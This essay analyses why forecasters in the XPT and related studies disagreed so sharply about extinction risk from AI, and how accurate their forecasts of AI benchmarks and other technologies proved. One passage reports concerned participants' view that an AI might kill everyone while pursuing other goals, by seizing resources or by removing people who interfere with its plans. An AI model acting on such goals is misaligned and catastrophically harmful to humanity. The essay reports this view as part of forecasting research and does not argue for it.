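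The camps seem to have given each other's opinions very little weight. If a forecaster at 25% and another at 0.1% had each given the other's log-odds as much weight as their own, both would have ended at about 1.8%. Instead, the concerned group's median moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. If deference explained all of that movement, the concerned group would have given the sceptics' view about 5% of the weight, and the sceptics would have given the concerned group's view about 3%. Most participants who changed their forecasts gave reasons other than deference, so the true weights were probably lower.

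### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues link the disagreement to broader world views. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, after humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents.

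Each starting point gives a rough estimate of the risk before anyone considers the details of AI. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which suggests an extinction risk of around 0.03% per century. Someone who asks how other species fared after humans arrived could easily start above 10%. Two people can agree that both records are accurate and still disagree about which one applies to AI. At least one concerned participant became less worried after learning more about how often non-human species had gone extinct since humans arose.

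The camps also differed in how far they trusted theory. The concerned group was more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. According to a paper one sceptic quoted, researchers in most fields can check a theory against observations or an accepted mathematical model, but neither was available for AI risk. The sceptic thought this made a productive debate difficult.

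If general world views matter, the disagreement should extend beyond AI, and it does to some degree. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others. A general outlook would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of choosing larger numbers for unlikely events.

People with different world views should also disagree about danger even when they expect similar technology. In the 2023 project, one sceptic expected faster progress in robotics than one concerned participant did, but saw less reason to worry. The sceptic gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system would be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car, and would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. The concerned participant gave the same achievement a 33% chance, but would have raised their estimate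 of catastrophe from 17.5% to 21%.

Several concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions, so the split was not simply between practised forecasters and theorists. In Field's survey, AI experts also divided roughly into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. But these are views about AI itself, and may be what a broader outlook is supposed to explain.

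Rosenberg and colleagues inferred participants' world views from what they wrote during the project, so "world view" could easily become a name for whatever disagreement was left after people had exchanged their arguments. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure participants' outlooks before a debate, for example by asking how much they trust long theoretical arguments about subjects other than AI. The explanation would be much stronger if the answers predicted both participants' estimates of AI risk and which arguments persuaded them.

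### Feedback that never arrives

In their journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed their views. A forecaster who ignores contrary evidence about next year's events risks a bad score and some embarrassment, but that risk almost disappears for a question about 2100. The organisers knew about this problem. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described existential risk as a field with slow feedback about accuracy.

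Selective reading can create a large disagreement among people who start with the same estimate. Suppose there are ten independent arguments about AI risk, five of which should double the odds a reader assigns to catastrophe and five of which should halve them. Someone who starts at 3% and reads all ten will end at 3%. But someone who reads all five alarming arguments and only two of the reassuring ones will end at about 20%, while someone who reads all five reassuring arguments and only two of the alarming ones will end at about 0.4%.

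If selective reading caused the disagreement, making people read the arguments they had missed should reduce it. FRI did much of this in 2023, especially with the sceptics, whose median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Confirmation-seeking could still explain the result if participants read the unwelcome arguments and then discounted them, but discounting is harder to observe than a failure to read.

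Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, as one would expect if people become less careful when nobody can check their answers. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

However, the first finding also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people at most tasks should give fairly ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, just as a climate scientist may make an unremarkable forecast for next summer and a worrying one for the end of the century. The difference between someone's short-range and long-range forecasts can't show whether they made the long-range ones carelessly.

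The second finding is also ambiguous, because anyone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too. But proponents of AI risk learned something new when they discovered that other people's forecasts were lower than they had expected, and by Aumann's reasoning this should have lowered their own estimates. Carlsmith could say he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, but participants who had guessed too high could not fully make the same claim.

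Both findings are about the people most worried about AI. Sceptics with the same bias would give ordinary short-range forecasts but extremely low long-range ones, and would expect other people's estimates to be lower than they were. Their bias would be harder to notice, because 0.1% and 0.001% look almost the same in percentage points even though one is a hundred times the other.

An experiment could test both camps for bias. Researchers would show everyone the same description of a safety evaluation, tell half of each camp that it had found dangerous abilities and the other half that it had not, and ask everyone to rate the method. Sceptics who rated the method lower when it found danger, or concerned participants who rated it lower when it found none, would be judging the evidence by its conclusion. An unlikely result can be a fair reason to suspect a method, so researchers would have to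 account for this, which they could do by asking a third group to rate the method before hearing any result.

### Whose opinions people trust

Each camp's best near-term crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants might follow their peers because they take the change as a sign of new information, or because disagreeing with them is uncomfortable. Rosenberg and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, but leave separating the two to future research.

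Pressure from colleagues should weaken when nobody knows who gave which answer. Most XPT participants used anonymous usernames, and members of MIT's Delphi panel also commented anonymously, yet sharp disagreements remained in both studies. This is some evidence that fear of disapproval was not the main cause of the disagreements. But anonymity does not remove all social influence, since people who have built a career or a circle of friends around a view may want to keep that view even when they answer anonymously.

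If participants relied on their peers for information, we need to explain why they learned so little from the other camp. In the example, Anna can learn from Ben's estimate only if she thinks he handles evidence about as well as she does. Many participants did not think this about their opponents. The sceptic who would not follow the alignment researchers had not been convinced by them in 2023, and so reasoned that a later change in the researchers' views would matter only if there was a good reason for it.

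Another sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". If that is true, a hundred worried researchers who all learned from the same few authors provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. A concerned participant could make a similar complaint about superforecasters who all extrapolate from the same historical record. Each camp can therefore dismiss the other's numbers without doubting the intelligence of the people who gave them.

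The reasoning can become circular. Someone who is sure that AI will not kill everyone will naturally see people who predict it as unreliable, and then treat that unreliability as a reason not to change their own estimate. Track records could provide independent evidence of who is more reliable, but the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-range questions.

FRI's design may have encouraged loyalty by dividing people into two named groups. The sceptic who complained about silos wrote of a "risk-concerned team" and a "risk-skeptic team", but elsewhere put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned about the risk too. Researchers would need to run a similar project without the groups to find out whether the labels made a difference.

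### People chosen because they disagreed

FRI's choice of participants also made the 2023 project a hard test of persuasion. All the sceptics had already been exposed to the case for AI risk for months in the XPT, and anyone it had persuaded to put the risk above 1% was not eligible for the sceptical group. Many members of the concerned group worked on AI safety and had probably heard the usual objections.

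Suppose 100 people hear an argument and 30 accept it. If researchers then recruit only from the other 70 and repeat the argument, they will persuade hardly anyone. They might conclude that the participants are closed-minded, when they had recruited only people whom the argument had already failed to persuade.

If selection explains the result, people who are new to the subject should change their estimates more. Gates's interviews are weak evidence of this, though they produced no probabilities. Selection explains the XPT less well. FRI did not choose those participants for disagreeing about AI, yet neither side persuaded the other much there either. The XPT's AI experts may have chosen their work partly because they were worried about AI, but that would not explain why the superforecasters hardly changed their estimates.

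Selecting people for their extreme answers can also create a false appearance of convergence, because those answers are partly due to chance and the same people tend to give less extreme ones the next time. FRI collected new forecasts at the start of the 2023 project, so most of the sceptics' drift would have happened before the first measurement. This effect probably accounts for little of the small convergence FRI found.

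### Causes, forecasts and values

The camps might also have failed to agree because they value different things, in which case better evidence would not help much. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for moral disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-interview show often about science and technology. They used two language models to extract guests' arguments about AI and a third to combine the results. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified their conflicting premises.

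Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises into five types. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about whether to pause AI development only because they disagree about whether current systems are dangerous. The table compares each type's average share of the premises with its average share of the root disagreements.

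| Type of premise | What it is about | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | How one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a word means | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only a ninth were about values. (The definitional shares are the remainder after subtracting the other four.) The speakers often discussed current facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely.

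For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, according to Koçak and colleagues. They differ over whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argued that people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compared permanently controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine.

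The same method found more disagreement about values when guests discussed AI companions. A third of the disagreements in that debate were evaluative, so the method can detect disagreements of this kind. However, the debate was small, and the difference between this share and the share of evaluative premises could be due to chance.

Another reason for caution is that podcast guests may say what sounds persuasive, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that speakers' stated reasoning may differ from their private reasoning. Speakers left 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the whole collection unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked. This supports the extraction step but does not show that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

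FRI's project points in the same direction. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, and all of them are predictions:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The sceptics did not seem to care less about human survival than the other camp. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

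One causal disagreement that persisted through long discussion was about the goals AI systems would have. The sceptics thought that AI systems could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One of them asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants thought that an AI might kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, either by using the land, energy and materials people depend on or by removing people because they could interfere with its plans. Another sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and expected some other sceptics to consider that high.

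Both sides understood the possibility but disagreed about how likely it was, and they could not settle the question by studying existing AI systems. Koçak and colleagues suggest that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements, but this may take a long time when the disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet.

Their results also complicate the explanation based on world views. Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used similar mixes of premises, but the mixes should differ if optimists relied on the historical record and pessimists on theory. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. This could be because pessimists are more willing to use long arguments, but Koçak and colleagues suggest that they may have felt they had to explain themselves more fully.

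### Which explanations survive

Different starting points are the most plausible reason why the camps were so far apart. They explain why people who expect similar technology disagree about its danger, and why arguments that everyone had read had little effect. But there is still little evidence that the camps differ in a general world view that extends beyond AI. A conflict of moral values does not explain the findings well.

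The camps learned little from each other's estimates, and distrust of the other side's reasoning explains this better than their starting points alone. Some participants expressed that distrust openly. Selection probably made the problem worse in 2023, because FRI had recruited people who had already heard many of the arguments and remained unconvinced.

Confirmation-seeking and social pressure remain largely untested as causes. Researchers could test for social pressure by asking each participant for two forecasts, one seen only by the organisers and one shared with colleagues. If the two regularly differed, at least some of the apparent disagreement would come from what people were willing to say in front of their colleagues.

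## Are deliberated estimates more accurate than first answers?

The two camps would have more reason to listen to each other if one of them had a better forecasting record. Enough of the XPT's shorter-range questions have now resolved to compare those forecasts with what happened. The results are evidence about which group forecast better and weaker evidence about whose extinction estimates to trust. They provide very little evidence about whether four months of discussion made anyone more accurate.

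### How the XPT forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. (It counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, compared with McCluskey's 59, probably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.) The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

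Both groups underestimated AI progress. FRI looked at the probabilities they had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It did the same for gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The penalties in the table use the squared-distance rule described earlier, with each result treated as an event that happened.

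| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' penalty is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. If no AI system had won gold in time, their penalty would have been 0.023², or 0.0005, and the experts' would have been 0.007. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% every time would have had a penalty of 0.25 on each row, and so would have beaten both groups. These penalties only illustrate the scoring rule. FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which lets it combine questions about percentages, prices and dates.

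The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four AI results but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

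In these examples, the specialists expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups tied overall despite the difference on AI, and that tie depends on FRI's mix of questions. A tournament with more questions about benchmarks would probably have favoured the experts.

The mix of questions also explains why individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecaster who thinks hard about such questions can easily talk themselves into expecting something dramatic.

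### Did the discussion help?

FRI's summary of the results doesn't compare the forecasts participants made alone in the first stage with their final forecasts on the same questions, which is the comparison needed to tell whether discussion improved accuracy. FRI may not have enough data for a good comparison, since some participants first answered the shorter-range questions late in the tournament.

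Even if the final forecasts were better, four more months of news could be the reason, because FRI had no control group.

Individuals can become more accurate simply by moving towards each other, too. Suppose two people give an event a 10% and a 50% chance, and it happens. Their penalties are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. If they then split the difference and both say 30%, each has a penalty of 0.49. They have improved on average, but anyone who had averaged their first answers would already have had the 30%. In general:

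penalty of the average forecast = average penalty − variance of the forecasts

The variance here is 0.04, which equals the improvement. When a discussion only removes the variance, individual scores improve but the group's combined forecast stays the same. A fair test would compare the group's average or median before and after the discussion.

In FRI's results, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, an improvement more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Organisers can get that benefit from one-shot answers. Weak evidence suggests that the median forecasts also beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

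There is slightly more evidence about what happens when forecasters see results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters at first expected much too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched events more closely, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. The second-year comparison used forecasts from the XPT, so it is not independent of FRI's results, and different people may have answered each time.

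In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, traces his low forecasts to two errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, and the last is only 0.20.

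Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is his own assessment, and later forecasts have less time to go wrong. But the corrections are specific enough for others to apply.

### Forecasts made without discussion

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated, without any discussion, when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. As a group, they predicted the overall pace well. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks by February 2023 and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their average penalty for inaccuracy was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 50% longer, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor.

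The researchers were less accurate about which tasks AI would manage first. It had managed four of the eight tasks they had given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. Writing good Python code came earlier than they had predicted, while folding laundry and winning at the computer game Angry Birds were late. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 31% chance and received the same penalty as the researchers, 0.21. Levermore's method puts the researchers at a slight disadvantage, because he rounded their probabilities down when a date fell between two of their answers.

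Nobody can tell from the later rounds whether these researchers improved with practice. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

The December 2024 round produced a much worse forecast. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Portfolio points out that the survey's data were more than 18 months old when it appeared.

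The researchers' median of 2054 allowed for an early solution. Someone with that median who thought a solution equally likely in each year, given that none had been found yet, would have put the chance of one by September 2026 at about 4%. That forecast was still far off, and Todd's own was little better, at 7% by December 2027.

People who follow AI closely have done well at forecasting benchmarks one year ahead. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

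| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
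| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath's from 2% to 24%, so some respondents had a better starting point than others. The medians were accurate even though some individual answers were offhand. One respondent called an answer a naive guess, and a few forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum.

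The table can't show that one-shot answers are more accurate than the XPT's deliberated ones, because the AI Digest respondents forecast about a year ahead and the XPT participants forecast up to three. The AI Digest respondents had also chosen to answer a survey about fast AI progress, and progress was fast that year.

FRI's LEAP panel is a closer comparison because it forecast the same mathematics benchmark. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most members did. The AI Digest respondents had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The two surveys may have accepted different scores as official, but enthusiasts filling in a one-off questionnaire seem to have been more accurate than a standing panel of experts who answered later. On this question, who answered probably affected accuracy more than the survey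 method did.

Other panel forecasts were also low. Most members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

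Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His figures mostly agree with other sources where those are available. He gives 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 40.7%. He writes that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. But the panel's median expert forecast 3.4 hours, slightly more than METR's new measurement, so AI had only nearly reached the forecast. He also says events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, while its authors calculated 65% for 2025 and later revised this to 75%.

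His verdict on the company leaders is generous. He says that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long. He also chose which forecasts to score, and most of them are about benchmarks and revenue, where AI did unusually well. The AI Digest respondents expected more public concern than there was. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

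Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, found that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress had no overall bias toward overestimating or underestimating it. Metaculus users can read each other's comments and revise their forecasts, so the tournament was closer to deliberation than a one-shot survey, but it had no comparison group of people who forecast alone.

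### From benchmarks to extinction

FRI found no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, with a slight and statistically insignificant advantage for the later group. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

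A correlation near zero is weak evidence that no link exists. Scores on 38 questions reflect luck as well as skill, and luck pulls the correlation towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one times the square root of the share of variation in scores due to lasting skill. If that share were a tenth, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance with 169 people. FRI had also selected all the participants for expertise or a forecasting record, so they were alike in ability, which makes a link harder to detect.

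Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and those that were are closely related. Models that did well on MATH tended to do well on MMLU and at the Olympiad too, so anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress got all of these questions wrong. This overlap greatly affects how much weight the experts' better forecasts should get. The experts gave the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probabilities. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single observation of fast progress, the typical ratio of 2.8 to 1 is a better guide.

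A reader who initially trusted the two groups equally would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%, halfway between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Favoring the experts by 2.8 to 1 would raise this to 2.3%, and favoring them by 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. Both calculations assume that whoever is better at forecasting benchmarks is better at forecasting extinction by the same factor, which FRI's data do not support. The groups disagreed most about whether people would keep control of capable AI, and an AI winning an Olympiad medal is little evidence either way.

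Accuracy at one time horizon might carry over to another, at least when the two are close. Coefficient Giving found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts were worse about two years ahead than less than one year ahead. But Levermore knew of no evidence on whether people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well, and forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead than two years.

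### What a tie, a surprise or a late arrival is worth

The tie weakens one of the main reasons for preferring the superforecasters' estimates, their supposedly better record, but it doesn't favor the experts either. It is a reason for readers who had discounted the experts as alarmists to discount them less. The hydrogen price forecasts are a reason not to dismiss the superforecasters as ignorant about technology.

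The surprising speed of AI progress matters more because it suggests that AGI may arrive sooner. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If that was too low, their answers to the survey after the XPT indicate that their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 should rise from 0.225% towards 1%. The experts' estimate should rise too, so the two groups would remain far apart even if both were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070.

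Slow progress will be much less informative than fast progress. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, because the experts also thought it unlikely. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be even weaker evidence, because the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.35% and the superforecasters at 0.01%.
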